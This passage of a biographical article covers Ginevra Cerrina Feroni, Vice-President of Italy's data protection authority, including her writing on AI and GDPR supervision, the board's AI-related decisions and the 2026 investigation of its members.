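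Experience elsewhere suggests that government nominations do not keep political parties out. In 2026 the government chose Trifone Altieri, a former League deputy, to lead Italy's anti-corruption authority, but he withdrew after doubts about his independence. In *I ritardi nelle nomine alle autorità indipendenti*, Becchi (2026) found that all nine authorities he examined had renewed their leadership late at least once in the past twelve years. Where the government had a role, it usually caused most of the delay.

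Others want to keep politicians off the board. In October 2026, opponents attacked the president of Federprivacy, an association of privacy professionals, over his campaign on this issue and accused him of wanting a seat himself, according to Zazoom's *Basta politici nel collegio del Garante?* (2026). A ban on politicians would probably have excluded Ghiglia in 2020, but not a law professor like Cerrina Feroni, whichever party suggested her.

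Scorza's departure exposed a weakness in the limited vote, which guarantees the minority a seat only when a chamber fills two at once. With a single vacancy, each deputy still names one person, but the largest bloc can win on its own. Scorza's seat was still empty on 2 July 2026, when Stanzione urged Parliament to fill it, Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reported.

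## Work and public views as Vice-President

Within two years of her election, Cerrina Feroni was arguing that the Garante should supervise artificial intelligence as well as personal data. Her two main texts on the subject, a preface from 2022 and an essay from February 2023, are mostly about algorithms that score, sort and rank people. They predate the authority's action against ChatGPT and do not discuss chatbots.

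### The February 2023 essay on AI

*Intelligenza artificiale e ruolo della protezione dei dati personali* (2023) is based on a talk that Cerrina Feroni gave at the Chamber of Deputies in January 2023, at the launch of a book on AI and ethics. She is most concerned that machines will make important decisions about people by processing their data, including metadata such as the time and place of a message.

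She illustrates this with the Garante's cases. One company collected information about people from the web and gave them reputation scores. INPS, Italy's social security institute, used software to score the credibility of workers' medical certificates, and the Garante fined it. The health ministry wanted to group the whole population by illness and income to distribute health funding, and the Garante objected in March 2020 that no law allowed this. All three cases date from before Cerrina Feroni joined the board.

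Her account is not always exact. She writes that the Garante banned advertising screens that estimated the age, sex and attention of people passing through a railway station, but she states in a footnote that the Garante found them lawful on certain conditions.

Cerrina Feroni relies mainly on three articles of the GDPR. One of them, Article 22, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. Her examples are a mortgage, an insurance policy and a medical diagnosis. She credits the Garante with anticipating this principle, although a version of it was already in the EU's 1995 data protection directive. The word "solely" leaves a loophole, since a bank could ask an employee to approve whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed it in December 2023, when it held that a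 credit score can itself count as a decision if lenders rely on it heavily.

Article 35 requires organisations to assess the impact of high-risk processing before they begin it. Article 25 requires them to build data protection into a system from the design stage. Cerrina Feroni calls Article 25 "almost constitutional" because it puts values into technical design and so brings constitutional rights into the digital world.

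This is her most interesting idea, but it fits poorly with the 2022 preface, where she says that technology is neutral and only its use makes it good or bad. Article 25 makes more sense if technology is not neutral, because if engineers can design respect for rights into a system, they can also design it out. For example, a system that records far more about workers than it needs is a problem before any manager misuses it.

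In the essay, Cerrina Feroni also warned of over-regulation. She thought the EU's AI Act, then still a draft, overlapped heavily with the GDPR. The draft defined AI so broadly that it covered some statistical methods, and most of its high-risk areas, such as health, education and immigration, involved personal data. She thought only infrastructure would fall under the AI Act alone. The two laws also approached risk differently. The GDPR makes organisations responsible for judging their own risks, while the draft had them comply with standards set from above.

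The final AI Act addressed some of these concerns. It expressly safeguards data protection law, as Lattanzi (2026) points out in *Protezione dei dati personali tra AI Act e Convenzione quadro*. It also lets organisations build on their GDPR impact assessment when they assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights. Cerrina Feroni had objected that the draft gave individuals no way to intervene, and the final text includes a right to an explanation of some decisions. But she was right to expect a double burden, since a hospital that buys a diagnostic system still has to comply with both the Act and the GDPR.

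### Who should supervise AI

In her 2022 preface, *Il Garante per la protezione dei dati personali come Garante dell'Intelligenza Artificiale*, Cerrina Feroni calls the authority the "natural" recipient of the AI Act's supervisory powers. She argues that no other authority, existing or new, could have as much practical and theoretical knowledge of the field.

She again cites cases as evidence, this time with decisions from her own term. In July 2021 the Garante fined the delivery company Deliveroo 2.5 million euros over its treatment of about 8,000 riders. Deliveroo recorded each rider's position every 12 seconds, kept the routes for six months, and did not make clear how its algorithms assigned orders and shifts. In 2022 the Garante fined the American company Clearview AI 20 million euros. Clearview had built a database of more than 10 billion images from the web and sold a face-search service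 based on it.

Cerrina Feroni also mentions a bank that wanted to analyse customers' behaviour on its website to detect identity theft. In 2016 the Garante approved the plan but required the bank to collect only the data it needed for security. This supports her claim that the authority can make a system safer without blocking it.

The record shows that the Garante had regulated algorithms well before the AI Act. This record is weaker evidence that the authority could do everything the Act requires, because supervisors must also judge whether a system is accurate, robust and properly documented, and a system can fail on these points without misusing anyone's data.

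In the 2023 essay, Cerrina Feroni is more cautious and asks only for a "central role" for data protection authorities. She considers dividing the work among several bodies, which would be reasonable because AI is used in every sector, but could lead to different rules and levels of supervision. She notes that another proposal, a new authority for digital rights, seemed to have been ruled out in the debate because the rights concerned were not new. She argues for the Garante on the grounds that it has the expertise and that people have established ways of enforcing their rights through it.

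Parliament instead made the Agency for Digital Italy and the National Cybersecurity Agency the main AI authorities under Italy's 2025 AI law, while the Garante keeps its existing powers, according to the record of a September 2025 Senate debate (Senato, 2025). Both agencies answer to the government, which is a problem when the government uses the systems they supervise. The EU AI Act partly addresses this problem. Article 74 requires data protection authorities, or bodies that meet similar conditions of independence, to supervise high-risk AI used in areas such as policing, migration and justice.

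Cappai (2025), in *Protezione dei dati personali e intelligenza artificiale*, looks for a division of powers that would preserve the Garante's role as guardian of data protection without undermining the aims of AI regulation. This is more realistic than giving the Garante all the powers, as Cerrina Feroni proposed in 2022. The details were still under discussion in July 2026, when Stanzione presented to two committees of the Chamber the authority's position on a draft decree about the national authorities' powers (*Audizione del Presidente del Garante per la protezione dei dati personali*, 2026).

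### Personal data and democratic power

In 2024 Cerrina Feroni gave a keynote on whether AI needs a constitution. Its Italian title began "Stato di Diritto Umano", roughly "a human rule of law". Her earlier essay suggests a sceptical answer, because if Article 25 of the GDPR already brings constitutional rights into the design of AI, enforcing it is more urgent than writing a constitution for AI.

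She explained the political side of her thinking in an interview with the online newspaper Il Sussidiario in about November 2024, when Italian prosecutors were investigating several cases of illegal access to confidential databases. In one case, a bank employee had looked at politicians' accounts. Another involved Equalize, a private company suspected of spying on politicians. The press called the affair *dossieraggio*, the compiling of secret files on people.

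Cerrina Feroni argues that whoever controls personal data holds power. When officials or companies secretly know a great deal about citizens, the balance between government and governed shifts towards those with the information. Privacy therefore supports democracy as well as individuals. She rejects the phrase "I have nothing to hide" because authoritarian governments have always liked the idea of citizens being transparent and treated a wish for secrecy as suspicious.

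This goes well beyond the usual argument for database security, and it is persuasive for the cases she was discussing. A stranger who has a politician's bank records could use them for blackmail, and voters may never find out why the politician changed position.

She told Il Sussidiario that no database can be completely secure. She wanted high security standards, constant checks, more investment and, if Parliament saw a need, specific laws against *dossieraggio*. The Garante had set up a task force drawn from several departments, but it often had to wait for prosecutors to finish preliminary investigations before obtaining seized documents. The task force was still carrying out inspections more than a year later, according to Garante Privacy's *Relazione sull'attività 2025*.

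She also said that the authority was badly understaffed, with about 160 people. Complaints and reports had risen from 12,921 in 2021 to 30,880 in 2022 and 120,311 in 2023. The 2023 total was almost four times the 2022 total, an increase of about 290%, though she called it almost 400%. The total is also a poor guide to how much work each case involves. In 2025 the Garante responded to 145,846 reports but only 4,288 formal complaints. Even so, 160 people are very few for that volume.

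An objection to her view of privacy and democracy comes from a reply to an article by Scorza on the Nexa mailing list, hosted by the Polytechnic of Turin. The reply accepts that the GDPR can protect individuals, because if large technology companies stopped receiving someone's data, their ability to influence that person would fall sharply within a year or two as the data went out of date. But the companies would keep the behavioural models they had already built, which would work for much longer on other people with similar profiles. On this view, privacy law can reduce the harm to individual freedom but cannot restore democracy by itself.

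The GDPR still applies when a company uses such a model on an identifiable person, because the company needs some data about that person to do so. Data protection authorities can also stop companies from collecting data for future models, and in 2025 the Garante worked to prevent the mass collection of web data for AI training. Neither point fully addresses the power a company gains from knowing how millions of people tend to react. The objection therefore shows that protecting personal data is not enough to protect democracy. Cerrina Feroni's examples require only the narrower claim that democracy needs such protection, which the objection does not weaken.

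The GDPR's own aims are also in tension. Fondazione Luigi Einaudi (2025), in a report on AI and law, calls data the "fuel" of AI and notes that the regulation aims both to protect people and to let their data circulate. Cerrina Feroni says that privacy and digitalisation must advance together, and that this works when ministries consult the Garante early. Her advice is sensible for a new school or hospital database, but less helpful when a company's business depends on collecting as much data as possible.

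She returned to the theme in an interview with the association Cittadinanza Digitale on 10 December 2025. A newsletter from the defence ministry's data protection officer (Responsabile della Protezione dei Dati personali della Difesa, 2026) lists the interview under a title about AI, personal data and "the challenge of a digital democracy".

### The board's decisions on AI

The authority's President, Stanzione, signed its best-known AI measure alone. On 30 March 2023 he used his urgent powers to stop OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and the company blocked ChatGPT there. On 11 April the board set conditions for lifting the measure, and ChatGPT came back at the end of the month. In December 2024 the Garante announced a fine of 15 million euros against OpenAI. The company appealed, and a Rome court suspended the fine in March 2025 while it considered the case.

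The deepfake warning of 18 December 2025 was a decision of the whole board. Deepfakes here are realistic fake recordings or images made with AI from a real person's voice or likeness. Garante Privacy's *Avvertimento nei confronti degli utilizzatori dei servizi di generazione di contenuti multimediali* (2025) lists all four members, including Cerrina Feroni, as present. Scorza was the rapporteur, the member who presents a case to the others, and signed the text with Stanzione and the secretary general. As usual, the decision does not record individual votes.

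The board warned people and organisations using these services that they will probably break the GDPR if they use someone's voice or image without a legal basis and without first informing that person. It said the services could be used for fraud, defamation and impersonation. It also reminded the companies that provide these tools that they must consider data protection when designing them.

A warning carries no fine, although ignoring it may lead to one. The warning also leaves a large gap because the GDPR does not cover purely personal or household activity, so it may not apply to someone who makes a fake video and never shares it. Publishing the warning in Italy's official gazette was still useful, since many users probably do not think of another person's voice as personal data.

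The text appeals to "informational self-determination", the idea that people should decide what others know about them. Cerrina Feroni had used almost the same words in her 2024 interview. The concept has been common in European privacy law since a 1983 judgment by the German Constitutional Court, so the similarity does not show that she drafted the passage.

In other AI cases in 2025, the authority restricted the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek and Clothoff, an app that makes fake nude images. It suspended facial recognition at Milan's Linate airport, where a central archive held the biometric data of more than 24,500 passengers. It also warned a start-up whose software used AI to estimate workers' stress from their chat messages. The Garante took these actions, and Garante Privacy does not specify her role in them.

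Cerrina Feroni also took part in an urgent decision on Amazon's Italian logistics company in February 2026, with Stanzione as rapporteur. At a warehouse with about 1,800 workers, managers had used software to keep notes on employees' illnesses, families and strikes. The software also scored absences, giving frequent short ones a higher score than a few long ones, and then prompted managers to speak to the worker. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 24 febbraio 2026* (2026) bans the company from using the notes, with immediate effect, but does not ban the scoring formula.

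### The Rome investigation

On 15 January 2026, Italy's financial police searched the Garante's offices on the orders of Rome prosecutors. All four members were under investigation for alleged embezzlement and corruption, according to LaPresse's *Rome* (2026). Being under investigation in Italy is not a formal charge or a finding of guilt.

Cimmarusti reports in *Searches at the Garante della Privacy* that prosecutors suspect Cerrina Feroni and the authority's other three members of claiming expenses unrelated to their official duties and misusing an official car. Prosecutors also suspect the four of giving the airline ITA Airways only a formal sanction for data protection irregularities in return for executive-class cards worth 6,000 euros each.

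Other parts of the investigation, including one about the lease on Stanzione's home in Rome, do not concern her. Cimmarusti also reports that ITA's data protection officer in 2022 and 2023 belonged to a law firm that Scorza had founded and where his wife was still a partner.

Stanzione told reporters he was calm. The report quotes no reply from Cerrina Feroni. In November 2025, before the searches, the board denied separate press reports about outsiders entering its offices for a "clean-up operation". Garante Privacy's *Garante smentisce indiscrezioni stampa* (2025) states that Scorza was the only board member in the building on the day in question and stayed a few minutes. That statement was on behalf of the whole board and does not address the prosecutors' allegations.

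The criminal inquiry was still under way on 10 June 2026, according to Ottopagine's *Garante Privacy, la Corte dei conti indaga sulle spese del collegio* (2026). By then the Court of Auditors, which pursues the misuse of public money, had also opened a case against all four members over expenses in 2021. It put the alleged loss at about 11,000 euros, and the members still had to submit their defence.

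Six days after the searches, Pietro Paolo Gilardino argued in Verfassungsblog's *Independence as Immunity* (2026) that the scandal exposed a weakness in the GDPR, which protects data protection authorities from outside pressure but provides too little outside scrutiny of their members' conduct. He proposed a European ombudsman to examine members' ethics and finances without interfering in privacy decisions, as well as regular reviews by other authorities.

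Gilardino goes too far when he treats the allegations as "empirical evidence" of systemic failure, because no court had tested them. "Immunity" is also the wrong word for members who face both prosecutors and the Court of Auditors. But his proposal does not depend on their guilt. The Court of Auditors served its papers shortly before the time limit for the 2021 expenses ran out, and a regular outside audit could have settled the same questions years earlier.

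### The board since January 2026

Scorza resigned in the same month as the searches. The timing suggests a connection with the investigation, but the resignation is not an admission of guilt. Stanzione appealed for a replacement in July, Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reported, but gave no reason for the resignation.

According to Garante Privacy, Cerrina Feroni was still in office and the seat was still vacant when the board adopted its opinion on the AI decree on 14 July 2026. There have been no reports since then of a new member or of her leaving office. Any two of the three remaining members can outvote the third, so her vote now carries more weight than it did on the full board.

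The board's term ends in 2027, and the annual report of July 2026 was probably its last, according to ADVANT Nctm's *2025 annual report of the Italian Data Protection Authority* (2026). Cerrina Feroni may stay on, as the previous board did, if Parliament is late in electing a new board.
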